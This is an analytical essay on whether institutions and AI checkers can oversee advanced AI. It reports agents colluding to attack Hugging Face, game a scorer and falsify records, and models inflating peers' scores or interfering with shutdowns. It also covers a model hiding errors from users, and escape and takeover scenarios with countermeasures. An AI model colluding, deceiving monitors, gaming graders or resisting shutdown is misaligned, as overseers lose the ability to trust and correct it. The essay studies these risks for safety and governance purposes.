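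Drexler replies that AI systems may want to collude without being able to. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, which adapts a section of his 2019 report, restates his plan to use many different systems, any one of which could expose a deception.

If each system has a 5 per cent chance of revealing a shared secret, two systems will keep it 90 per cent of the time, 20 systems 36 per cent, and 100 systems less than 1 per cent. But this calculation also assumes that the systems decide independently. If they are copies that all reason alike, they will all reveal the secret or all keep it, so 100 systems are as likely to keep it as one. Drexler's argument therefore depends at least as much on the systems' diversity as on their number.

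His case is strongest for systems that answer separate questions through channels people control. It is weaker for agents that work for days with access to shared software, because they may have ways to communicate with each other that people don't know about.

### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack is the best-documented case of large-scale cooperation between AI agents that were supposed to be separate. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported for METR that about 1,200 agents at OpenAI found a way to communicate. The agents sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

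Many of the agents had accidentally received hacking tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how the automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Some agents handed out assignments, and others ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances but might help the rest. More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the shared message board before the attack joined in. They recognised that the attack was outside their task, but thought it would help the group and were generally inclined to help their peers. One researcher told the investigators that training had rewarded collaboration in certain cases, which might explain some of this behaviour.

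The agents also believed, wrongly, that another AI system would read the records of their work and disqualify them for cheating. This didn't deter them, and they tried to falsify the records instead. The investigators found false entries in about 7 per cent of the records they examined, though all of these entries were small tests.

The attack met most of the conditions that *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* lists as favourable to collusion.

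| Condition that favours collusion | The agents in the attack |
|---|---|
| Few participants | No, about 700 took part |
| A partial group is enough | Yes, the attack went ahead without those who stayed out |
| Similar histories and goals | Yes, about 95% were copies of one model, and they wanted to fool the same scorer |
| Free communication | Not by design, but they found a shared channel |
| Repeated dealings with visible actions | Yes, over several days |
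| Shared knowledge of the situation | Largely, because they exchanged notes about it |

Nearly all the remaining 5 per cent were copies of a second OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The attack therefore shows that copies of one developer's models with a common task can cooperate on a large scale even when people meant to keep them apart. It is much weaker evidence about rival systems with opposed goals. Nobody had told any of these agents to watch the others, so none of them betrayed a role as a checker. A reader discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* quotes a passage about one agent that judged the activity malicious and declined to take part. In Drexler's scheme one honest participant could have exposed the plan, but here the others could carry on without that agent.

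The investigators themselves relied on a checker that wasn't independent. They had more material than people could read in the time available, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, although some of the attackers were copies of the same model. It often adopted the point of view of the agent it was studying. In one case it failed to make clear that an agent's conduct was malicious and deceptive, and when the investigators asked a second copy to review this, that copy suggested the first might have exaggerated. Wijk and colleagues saw no specific sign that the model was lying, but they couldn't rule it out, because innocent bias would have looked much the same as a deliberate cover-up.

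### Models that protect other models

Other experiments in 2026 did use models as checkers. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, a model typically had to assess another AI agent, knowing that a bad result would lead to the agent's shutdown. All eight models tested sometimes protected the other agent, for example by inflating its score or interfering with the shutdown. They did so more often, at rates of up to 99 per cent, when records showed that the agent had been cooperative. According to Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026), some models graded accurately only when they thought people were watching. Dawn Song, who led the research, told Fortune that the prompts never mentioned protecting anyone.

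*Peer-Preservation in LLMs* repeated the main tests on five of the models. It confirmed the direction of the effect but not its size, and one model's results differed from the original by more than 20 percentage points. The replication also replaced the AI agent with a human employee who would lose their job after a bad assessment. The four models in this test protected the human about as much as the AI agent. They may be reluctant to harm anyone they have worked with, and they don't seem to be siding with AI against people.

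This is somewhat reassuring about the models' motives, but a checker that inflates scores out of kindness is as useless as one that does it out of loyalty. Some models openly refused the task instead, which is much less dangerous because overseers can see a refusal and find another checker. The experiments tested whether models would shield a poor performer from shutdown, but not whether they would come forward with evidence of another model's wrongdoing, as Drexler's honest critic must.

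### Making checkers more independent

Buying checkers from different developers, the most obvious remedy for shared error, does little by itself. Kim and colleagues found that, after allowing for other factors, models from the same company agreed on their mistakes only about 2 percentage points more than models from different companies on one leaderboard and 7 points more on the other. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that an auditor from a different model family shared no fewer errors with the judge. Pairing a model that was reluctant to reach a verdict with a decisive one did help in that study. Retraining the same model isn't enough either. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), a second judge that differed only in the random seed used for training increased the panel's effective size by just 0.11 of a judge.

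The board would do better to test candidates on known violations and choose a pair that miss different ones. Knowing which company built a system is more useful for judging the risk of collusion, because a rival developer's system isn't a copy and the rival may profit from exposing a fault. Even so, both systems might prefer weaker oversight.

Giving checkers narrow tasks helps with both problems. A program that only compares the version a company tested with the version it released has no goals that colluding could serve, and it may have very different blind spots from a language model. But like any narrow checker, it catches only one kind of violation.

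Overseers could also reward checkers for reporting each other. Suppose collusion is worth 10 to a checker if nobody reports it and −10 if another checker does, while reporting is worth 2. The checker should report if it thinks there is more than a 40 per cent chance that another will. If there is only one other checker, with a 3 per cent chance of reporting, it does better to collude. If there are 19 others, each with the same 3 per cent chance and acting independently, the chance that at least one reports is 44 per cent, so it does better to report. But if the checkers are copies of each other, each could reason that the others will do whatever it does, and so stop fearing that they will report it. The overseers would also have to offer something the checkers wanted, and reward only verified reports, or checkers might invent violations.

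Removing shared memory makes it harder for checkers to build trust or return favours. Models protected cooperative partners more than uncooperative ones, which gives this some support, although they protected both. At OpenAI, however, messages on the board would have survived even if an agent's memory had been reset. Agents also understood very terse messages from unfamiliar agents, perhaps because copies of a model working on similar tasks already have much in common. Wiping memory therefore helps only if overseers also close the channels through which checkers could leave notes, and it does nothing about shared blind spots.

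Human spot checks add a different kind of checker, and people's mistakes seem to be less alike than those of AI models. On Kohli's measure, human annotators were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the AI panel on the same three datasets. People can also plant known violations among the real cases. If only 6 per cent of violations get past both of two checkers, about six in every 100 planted ones should too, and a much higher number would be a sign of a problem. The test would fail if the checkers could recognise the planted cases and report only those.

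Spot checks work only if people can understand what they are checking. Wijk and colleagues tried to verify their AI analysts' work by hand, but the analysts wrote well over a thousand pages, and both those pages and the original messages were often hard to interpret. The investigators had to take much of the analysis on trust, which is a good reason to ask AI checkers for findings that people can confirm themselves.

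## Whether a superior agent would still need people

An AI system could win over the safety board and every AI checker and still need a technician to replace a failed cooling pump. It runs on chips that people make, in buildings that people supply with electricity, and it pays its bills through banks that can freeze its account. Any of these people can stop cooperating without out-arguing it. Rulers face the same limit because they need people to pay taxes and obey orders.

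An AI's dependence on people is in one respect harder to overcome than a board's oversight. The AI needs only three votes on one day to win over a board of five, but it needs the staff of a data centre, their suppliers and the power company to keep cooperating every day. However, these people normally do cooperate. A technician who hears a worrying rumour will probably still come to work, because she needs her wages and doubts that her colleagues would walk out with her. Their power to stop work is therefore of little use unless somebody has the authority to call for a stop and the others have agreed in advance to respond.

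### What people could withdraw

The table gives rough judgements, not measurements, for the four things that an AI system would find hardest to do without.

| Resource | Who controls it now | How quickly people could withdraw it | Main cost of withdrawing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Data-centre operators and power companies | Minutes at a prepared site, if staff also disconnect the backup supply | Every other service at the site stops |
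| New chips | A small number of manufacturers and their suppliers | Days to stop shipments, but years before installed chips wear out | Shortages for everyone else who needs chips |
| Repairs | Technicians and makers of spare parts | Hours to stop work, but weeks or months before much breaks down | Damaged equipment and unreliable services |
| Legal authority | Courts, banks, regulators and the company that owns the system | Hours to freeze an account, months to win a contested case | Unpaid suppliers and interrupted business |

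Cutting power is the fastest measure but also the easiest to escape, since a system that loses power at one site may be running at another. Chips are much harder to replace, because making them takes specialised machines and materials from many countries, but withholding them works slowly. If a tenth of a system's working chips failed each year without replacement, 59 per cent would still work after five years. Legal authority works only through people and organisations that obey the law. Cancelling a company's registration may lead its bank and electricity supplier to stop serving it, but the cancellation doesn't itself switch off any computers.

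Physical work may be the last of these things that an AI system needs people for. Suppose making chips involves 200 tasks and robots can do 190 of them. The people who do the other ten can still halt production, and each has more bargaining power than before. But there are fewer of them, so an AI system could more easily bribe them all or focus on automating their tasks.

### Shutting down many copies

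Leading AI models already run in several data centres at once. This need not make a shutdown much harder as long as all the copies are authorised, because the company knows where they are and can stop them with one command, provided the command still works. If a system has copied itself without permission, people have to find the copies before they can stop them.

Suppose people have a 95 per cent chance of finding and stopping the copies at any one site. If the outcome at each site is independent of the others, people have a 60 per cent chance of stopping every copy at ten sites, 8 per cent at 50 sites and less than 1 per cent at 100.

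Stopping most of the copies would still help, because an AI system's output depends on how many chips it can use. If a shutdown left a system with 1 per cent of its chips, it could do only about 1 per cent as much work. But it would regain its former size in fewer than seven doublings, so people would have to keep it from getting more computers while they looked for the remaining copies. A power cut also doesn't erase stored copies, so the system could start again unless somebody deleted them before turning the power back on.

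### The RAND study

If a hostile system had already spread around the world, governments might consider much more drastic measures. Vermeer (2025) examined three in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, written for the American research organisation RAND. He chose measures that could have global reach and that the United States might be able to carry out alone at short notice, so he left out cutting the power to particular data centres.

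The most violent option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground to create electromagnetic pulses, which can damage electronics. Each explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions. A windowless building with metal walls would weaken the pulse tenfold, and many data centres may be similarly protected. The pulses could also wreck power grids that people need to survive and to fight the AI system. Other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for the start of a nuclear war and retaliate.

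Shutting down the internet would make it harder for copies of the system to spread and coordinate. Vermeer thinks the most practical target might be the directory that translates website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run its central servers, and nine of them are based in the United States. Without those servers, most lookups would probably fail after a day, but a capable AI system could store the numerical addresses and use them directly. Physical disconnection would be more robust. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and certain groups of undersea cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but not stop it. Either approach would disrupt finance, public safety and other essential services, and people would have to hunt down the remaining copies without the internet.

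The remaining option is to release other AI programs against the rogue system. Some would multiply and use up the computing power it needed, while others would find its copies and delete them. The second kind might have an advantage, because people could give it whole data centres while the rogue system had to steal computers one at a time. But a program independent enough to win might itself escape human control. Vermeer thinks this option is more likely to work than the others, but calls it highly speculative.

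He concludes that none of these tools is likely to be reliable, which strongly supports preventing such a crisis. His conclusion is weaker evidence about whether an AI system would need people, because he assumes one that can already survive without human maintainers. A system that needed technicians every week would be easier to defeat, and if officials knew where it was running, they could cut the power there instead of attacking the whole internet.

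Vermeer also points out that planning with other countries beforehand would create more options in a crisis. RAND has rehearsed part of the American response in an exercise, run four times, in which participants played the president's senior security advisers during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025, *Infinite Potential*). Technicians and power companies would need similar practice, since the advisers can't disconnect a data centre themselves.

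### Doing the work and being able to stop it

Common measures of reliance on AI track how much it is used, but not who could stop it. A survey may count a firm as an AI user whether one employee drafts emails with it or it runs the whole warehouse. The share of a company's code that AI writes is more specific, but it leaves out who chooses the projects, who approves the code and who can cut off the system's access. The number of firms using AI and the share of code it writes can therefore both rise a long way while people keep full control. People can also lose control when AI does only a small part of the work, if that part includes managing passwords.

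Narayanan and Kapoor's 2024 figures showed that many American adults used generative AI but that it accounted for very little working time. These figures are too old to show how much people rely on it now, and they would not show whether an employer could manage without it.

A better test is how long an organisation could keep working with its AI systems switched off. If a hospital can run for a month on staff and simple software, its managers can stop a system they distrust without halting care. If it would have to turn patients away within an hour, they would find it much harder to exercise the same legal right. OpenAI's training pauses in 2026 are evidence of control over training, but they provide little evidence about whether the company's customers could go without its models for as long.

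### How a state could stop needing its citizens

People might also lose this leverage without any AI system trying to take it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call this gradual disempowerment. They argue that markets and states have served people partly because they needed people to work, make decisions and take part. As machines become better than people at nearly all of these things, institutions could drift away from human interests, even if AI capabilities improved only gradually.

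This might happen in a state that depends on taxes. In an invented example, the state raises 100 a year, 70 from taxes on wages and 30 from taxes on company profits. Firms then replace most of their workers with AI because it is cheaper. Wage taxes fall to 7, while taxes on profits rise to 150. The state's income has grown to 157, but wage earners now provide less than 5 per cent of it. A general strike would once have cut off most of the state's income, but now it would have little effect on it. Officials have more reason to worry that the AI companies will move abroad.

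Next, the state automates its own work. AI systems assess claims, write regulations and patrol the streets, so a minister who gives an unjust order no longer needs thousands of clerks and police officers to carry it out. Elections continue, but politicians rely on AI systems to work out what laws to pass and what the existing ones mean. If the government starts to neglect its citizens, they can still vote and complain, but it no longer depends on them for anything they could refuse to do.

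Each step in this example is legal, so an auditor looking for misconduct would not find any. Each step is also probably popular, since services get cheaper. Weingast's citizens could unite against a clear violation, but here it is hard to say when people should have resisted.

David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, went further in an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in August 2025, arguing that people could lose control in this way even if every AI system did exactly what it was told.

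### Would people keep the money?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, rough notes written after a couple of days with the argument, objects that people can lose their wages without losing their wealth. If AI systems earn nothing for themselves, all income will go to the human owners of capital. If they do earn wages, governments can tax them at more than 50 per cent. The notes concede that a few owners and officials could end up with most of the power, but say it is hard to see how those few would lose it too, especially if they had truthful AI advisers. They offer a guess that, if alignment is solved, everyone being disempowered is about ten times less likely than an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

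*Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* responds by comparing people living off the work of AI systems to the landed aristocrats who, before the Industrial Revolution, owned almost all the capital in most societies and controlled their politics. It argues that owning all the capital at the start would probably not keep people in control of a competitive AI economy, even if the rule of law survived.

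Suppose people own assets worth 100 that grow by 5 per cent a year, while AI systems control assets worth 1 that grow by 20 per cent. The AI systems' assets would be worth more after about 35 years, even if nobody took anyone else's property. If a tax halved the AI systems' growth rate, they would need almost a century to overtake people, even if people wasted the revenue. So the tax could protect people for a long time, but only if the state were still able and willing to collect it.

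One weakness of the comparison with aristocrats is that the new fortunes of the Industrial Revolution belonged to other people, whereas AI systems would have to acquire wealth of their own. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that there is no reason competition would lead to this, since an owner can let an AI system make as much money as possible without supervision and still keep the profits. This is a good argument about ownership but a less convincing one about control, because an owner who never checks what the system does may not notice when it stops acting for her.

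Even if the objection is right, it is not very reassuring about institutional checks. Humanity still has control if a few dozen company heads and officials can switch off the machines, but the safety board, the courts and most voters may have lost it.

### Would people resist?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse. They show a society sliding towards catastrophe without serious opposition, whereas he expects people to interpret what is happening, form movements and fight over it. He thinks the expectation of very powerful AI could alone cause major social conflict before such systems arrive. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* adds that a slow process gives people time to study the problem and respond, possibly with the help of AI.

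Some resistance seems very likely, so the decline probably won't be smooth, but the resistance may come too late to work. A strike works while employers need the strikers, and a refusal to pay taxes works while the state needs the money. If people wait until the harm is obvious, they may have little left to withhold. Jedlička's historical examples can't show whether resistance would come early enough, because the people in them were still needed.

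People might also not want to resist. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* makes the most convincing case it can for this, using a scenario in which about 20 leading AI companies and hundreds of others sell products based on the leading companies' models. Customers choose assistants that flatter them and play down the danger, then adopt beliefs that justify giving AI more control. Those who want truthful advice become a shrinking minority. The notes describe this scenario as more convincing than expected, but it depends on AI that is neither fully aligned nor actively seeking power. They argue that this probably wouldn't last, because people would meanwhile use millions of AI systems to work on alignment.

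### AI gaining power and people losing it

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales argues that AI systems could gain power without people losing any. He distinguishes power to do things from power over others. A researcher who develops a cure for cancer may become rich and able to do much more, but the patients she cures can also do more. But if one party illegitimately gains power over others, somebody else is worse off.

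Bales describes three ways people might be disempowered. In domination, AI systems have illegitimate power over them. In incapacitation, people lose the ability to build good lives, for example because they can't get food or shelter. In disenfranchisement, humanity loses its influence over the direction of civilisation. He is writing about AI systems that seize power, but the distinctions also apply to the tax-funded state. If the state paid every citizen a generous income and ignored their opinions, citizens would be disenfranchised but not incapacitated. The payments would continue only as long as whoever controlled the state wanted them to.

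Bales's analysis also shows that dependence can be dangerous. An AI system that needs human labour, or that people might shut down, has a reason to control them. Bales uses the term "Goldilocks zone" for the range in which a system is strong enough to do this but can still benefit from people or be threatened by them. Even there, it might prefer trade to force, because fighting is risky. A system beyond that range has no use for human workers and faces little threat from people, so it has less reason to control them. But if its goals call for ever more resources, it could still take the land and energy that people live on.

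Bales regards the arguments for such extreme goals and abilities as speculative. He also gives an example of people keeping some leverage without being useful. If people had weapons destructive enough to deter an attack, AI systems might leave them the Earth and take the rest of the galaxy. That would protect people's daily lives, but they would have no say in most of what civilisation became.

### Keeping leverage on purpose

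Companies probably won't keep enough leverage over AI by themselves. Suppose an electricity company could save $100 million a year by letting AI run its grid without human operators, and that keeping enough trained staff to take over would cost $30 million. The company would save $70 million if it kept the staff, but a rival that dismissed them would save the full $100 million and could charge less. A regulator could require every company to keep the staff and to practise running the grid without AI. Customers would then pay higher prices, and companies in countries without such a rule would have an advantage.

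Governments could also require data centres to have physical disconnects that no software can override, and divide the authority to use them among several bodies. Vermeer thinks the internet probably cannot be physically disconnected quickly unless people restructure it for that purpose, so adding disconnects later would be expensive. Saboteurs could target the disconnects, and a government could use them to silence its critics.

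Reserving a few steps in chip production and power generation for people would be cheaper than protecting jobs across the whole economy. They would have to be steps that an AI system couldn't quickly learn to do itself, and enough people would have to share the work that nobody could easily bribe or threaten them all. This would make production slower and more expensive, including production of the chips that hospitals and researchers need.

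Citizens' leverage over the state is harder to preserve. A citizen who lives on a government payment has nothing to withhold. If millions of citizens held voting shares in the companies that paid most of the taxes, they could together withhold something the state needed. They would have to keep those shares and be able to coordinate. Current owners would also have to give up some control, or taxpayers would have to buy it from them.

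Keeping people in control would lead to some worse decisions. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people are often selfish and incompetent, and that refusing to hand over control to a well-aligned AI system could be a grave mistake. People can reduce this problem by letting AI do most of the work while they keep the means to stop it. They would still sometimes stop a system that was right, and they would have to pay for staff, spare equipment and drills they might never need. These protections would also have to be in place early, because a system trying to avoid shutdown would have a reason to oppose them.

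## Whether alignment could protect without institutions

The pessimists think that once people have also lost their leverage, only technical alignment can protect them. But even if no institution could restrain a misaligned superintelligence, and researchers found a way to give an AI system whatever goals its developers choose, somebody would still have to decide whether a particular system had turned out well enough to release. Somebody would also have to make every developer use the method even when it is slow and expensive, settle whose goals the system gets, and stop others from stealing or retraining it. All of this means restraining people and companies, which courts, regulators and auditors can still do.

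### Deciding that a system is safe enough

No test can prove that a system is aligned, so whoever releases it has to judge how much risk is acceptable. Suppose 20 of 100 new systems are misaligned, and a set of tests catches 16 of them and passes all 80 aligned ones. Of the 84 systems that pass, 4 are misaligned, or about 5 per cent. If misaligned systems often recognise the tests, so that the tests catch only 4, 16 of the 96 systems that pass are misaligned, or about 17 per cent.

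Better research can lower these figures, but it can't determine what level of risk is acceptable. Suppose a release earns the company 10 if the system is aligned and costs it 40 if not. The company gains on average whenever the risk is below 20 per cent, so it would release in both cases. If the world gains 20 from a good release and loses 1,980 from a bad one, people would want the risk to be below 1 per cent before a release. The company would therefore release some systems that the public would want held back, even if its engineers measured the risk correctly and reported it honestly.

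Companies currently make this decision themselves. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, the chief executive and an official responsible for the policy make the final decision. The board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that rivals already pose. The policy requires an outside review only when a risk report covers a model that could greatly accelerate research and its public version omits important information. Reviewers have 30 days to comment, so their comments may arrive after the executives have decided. Anthropic (2026) has since let the trust request reviews and approve the reviewers, but the reviewers still can't stop a release.

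### What the tests can establish

Outside evaluators have usually tested finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. A misaligned model might do the most harm inside the company developing it, for example by interfering with the training of its successor. The danger also depends on how well the company monitors its models, which nobody can learn by examining the model alone.

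Developers have found worrying behaviour in models they were trying to align. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions during training for future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) summarises joint work with OpenAI showing that, as reinforcement learning goes on, models can increasingly favour what a grader prefers over what users or OpenAI's leaders have asked for. It is encouraging that researchers noticed these problems, but they can't tell from such findings how many others they missed.

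When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February, it judged that the model did not cross a threshold for automated AI research, but said that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. In its policy, Anthropic says it expects to remain able to argue that its models won't commit serious sabotage, but can't guarantee this because the models may become better at detecting and manipulating tests. It adds that AI systems may eventually do much of the research behind a risk assessment, so assessors should consider whether those systems have tampered with the evidence. Anthropic would then face the same problem as the safety board at the start of this report.

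Developers also look for hidden plans in the text a model writes while reasoning. This works only if the plan appears there in a form a monitor can recognise. Whether reasoning about subversion would be detectable is one of the four questions in Apollo's pilot at OpenAI, so OpenAI doesn't yet have an answer from outside the company. Researchers can also examine a model's internal workings. Rost notes that these methods now work on models in commercial use but identify individual features without explaining the model's decisions.

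Present methods can show that a model is misaligned in some respect, but not that it is fully aligned. This limits what any board or regulator could certify. It also weakens the sceptical view, because people who relied on alignment alone would have no good way of knowing whether they were protected.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic has gone further so far. On 15 October, it said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team this access and that METR would publish its risk assessments.

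Anthropic is also working with the consultancy Accenture, whose independence is less clear. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for Accenture's work and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

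On 16 November, OpenAI named four research organisations as assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They are METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. From early December, its staff will have six weeks to study a handful of models and some of OpenAI's own alignment tests. OpenAI must approve the staff and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which outsiders can't test for themselves. However, it may report which requests OpenAI refused, and OpenAI is not paying it.

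Apollo's team of six will stay for four months, but OpenAI chooses which employees the team may interview. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx points out that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the terms fall short of the September promise but welcomes the pilot, since nobody was forcing OpenAI to act.

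Even limited access may be an improvement. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had only six days on site. A six-week or four-month stay gives evaluators more time to check evidence themselves instead of leaving that to AI analysts.

Evaluators also need employees to tell them where to look, much as legislators need citizens to complain. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were really dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to a CNBC report carried in Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. OpenAI disputes this. One of the two said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Whatever the reason for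 the dismissals, frightened employees are unlikely to volunteer the most useful evidence.

Both companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September, a voluntary agreement that encourages them to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". The government's early access to new models is also voluntary, under a June executive order described in Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026). An Illinois law will require annual audits, but only from 2028.

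| Arrangement | What it can compel | What had happened by the start of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's scaling policy | Only what the company's leaders keep in it | Four revisions between February and July |
| Evaluators at Anthropic | Whatever access the company grants | METR's team began in October |
| Evaluators at OpenAI | The limited access in each agreement | Four assessors named, with Transluce due to start in December |
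| White House accord | Nothing | Both companies cited it when they announced evaluators |
| Illinois law | Annual audits from 2028 | No audits due yet |
| California's lawsuit against OpenAI | Whatever a court orders | Filed in November |

The lawsuit in the last row is the only item in the table that could already force a company to act. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". No court has tested that claim yet, and a ruling may take years.

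The accord may still have had some effect, because critics can judge a company against its public promise. But evaluators can only find out what a company is doing, mostly on the company's terms, and can't stop or punish it. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on development decisions.

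### Doing the work while rivals race

A developer that spends a year aligning a system may lose its customers to one that spends a month. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018) warned in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* that a race could lead developers to invest less in safety research, spend less time installing and testing controls, and avoid safety methods that need a lot of computing power or make the system perform worse. A technical breakthrough would solve this problem only if the new method took little time and computing power and didn't make the system perform much worse.

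Changes to Anthropic's policy show how competition can weaken a promise. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Anthropic dropped this commitment in the February 2026 version, arguing that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research.

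Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026) has a section on these commitments. If Anthropic has a significant lead in building a highly capable model, it will wait until it has a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it loses the lead. If it has strong evidence that all its close competitors can make such an argument, it will wait until it matches their level of safety. It makes no such promise if several companies are close together and some are careless, which is when a race would be most dangerous.

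The change is less drastic than it may sound. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, points out that Anthropic did not lower any of its existing protections. The company also says it remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the person who led the rewrite says that some of the old requirements had been distorting the company's safety work. A pause by one company might achieve little. But if every company reasons this way, none will pause, even if they would all prefer that everyone did.

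The promise to match careful competitors partly solves this, but it depends on evidence about all of them. If each of three competitors independently has an 80 per cent chance of providing strong evidence, all three will do so only about half the time. A regulator that could inspect every developer would supply the evidence, and if it could also penalise the careless ones, it would give them a reason to catch up. Anthropic in effect asks for an institutional check on itself and its competitors when its own policy says that its recommendations for the industry would probably work best if third parties governed all the leading developers and judged their safety arguments.

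### Whose intentions the system follows

A system's designers and the rest of society may want different things from it. A superintelligence that faithfully obeyed one person would cure a disease if she asked, but it would also help her cancel an election, and nobody else would be strong enough to stop it. Like Weingast's ruler once he needs nobody's support, she would be limited only by her own wishes, even though the engineers had made no mistake. This could be much better than a superintelligence that killed everyone, but it isn't what most people mean by protection.

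Designers could make an AI system refuse unlawful orders. The system would then have to know what the law was even when people disagreed about it, and courts normally settle those disagreements. If its owner could replace the judges or rewrite the law, the owner could make the orders lawful, and the refusal would protect nobody.

The designers could instead give the system good values of its own and let it overrule everyone, including its owner. Rost's objection about domination would still apply to even a benevolent system, because people couldn't effectively contest its decisions. He also cites David Estlund's point that knowing better than other people doesn't give anyone the right to rule them. Someone who cared only about good results might accept such a ruler anyway. But the designers would still have to choose its values beforehand, and a legislature could question them or overrule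 their choice at that stage. Anthropic publishes the "constitution" it trains its models to follow, so outsiders can criticise it, but the company writes it.

### Keeping a system aligned

Anyone who steals a model's weights and has enough computing power can try to retrain it for other purposes, and so can an employee with the right access. Suppose five developers each have an aligned system, and each system has a 3 per cent chance every year of being stolen or secretly retrained. If these risks are independent, the chance that this happens to at least one of them within ten years is 78 per cent.

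Anthropic's policy recommends that, once AI can dramatically accelerate research, the whole industry protect its models well enough that even well-resourced attackers would probably fail. It also recommends controls to stop insiders, including the chief executive, from bypassing a company's rules on using its models. But Anthropic does not commit to meeting these recommendations on its own. In May 2025, it had already excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that its security standard at the time had to cover.

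A rule that binds a company's chief executive needs someone outside her control to enforce it. Otherwise she could fire the staff who opposed her, or change the rule. Police and courts already deal with theft, and a regulator could require companies to divide access to a model's weights so that no one person could alter the model alone.

An aligned superintelligence would probably guard itself against thieves better than any police force could. But it would also have to distinguish legitimate retraining from sabotage. If it accepted changes from whoever had legal authority over it, some institution would have to determine who that was. If it refused all changes, people could never correct a mistake in its goals.

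### A means to alignment or a second line of defence

The sceptic can accept all this and still say that institutions are only a means to alignment. A driving test prevents some crashes but, unlike a seat belt, doesn't protect anyone during one. Regulators and evaluators might likewise make a misaligned superintelligence less likely, but they would be useless against one that appeared anyway.

This follows from the premise we granted at the start, and it is a good reason not to rely on the same institutions twice. But it also implies that technical work alone can't protect people. Suppose researchers have an 80 per cent chance of finding a workable method, and people then have a 90 per cent chance of success at each of the four remaining tasks. If the five outcomes are independent, the chance that all of them go well is 52 per cent. Making the research certain to succeed would raise it to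 66 per cent, while raising the other four chances to 97 per cent instead would raise it to 71 per cent. These numbers are invented, but the example illustrates why someone who cared only about alignment could still have good reason to work on institutions.

The comparison with a driving test also fits less well before a system becomes too strong to stop. Until then, testers who catch a flaw that the engineers missed are a real second line of defence, as when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. They might remain one afterwards if the superintelligence was imperfectly aligned but still accepted correction. Suppose it managed a country's water supply and gave too little weight to small villages. A court could hear the villagers' complaint and order a change, and the system would comply. The court could correct this error only because the engineers had succeeded at the more important task of making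 the system accept correction.

The sceptic's answer holds for a system that conceals its goals and refuses correction. Safety then depends almost entirely on finding the fault before the system is strong enough to resist, and present tests can't be relied on to do that. If alignment can't be verified in time, the remaining way to avoid the danger is to stop anyone from building the system, and a ban would depend even more on institutions.
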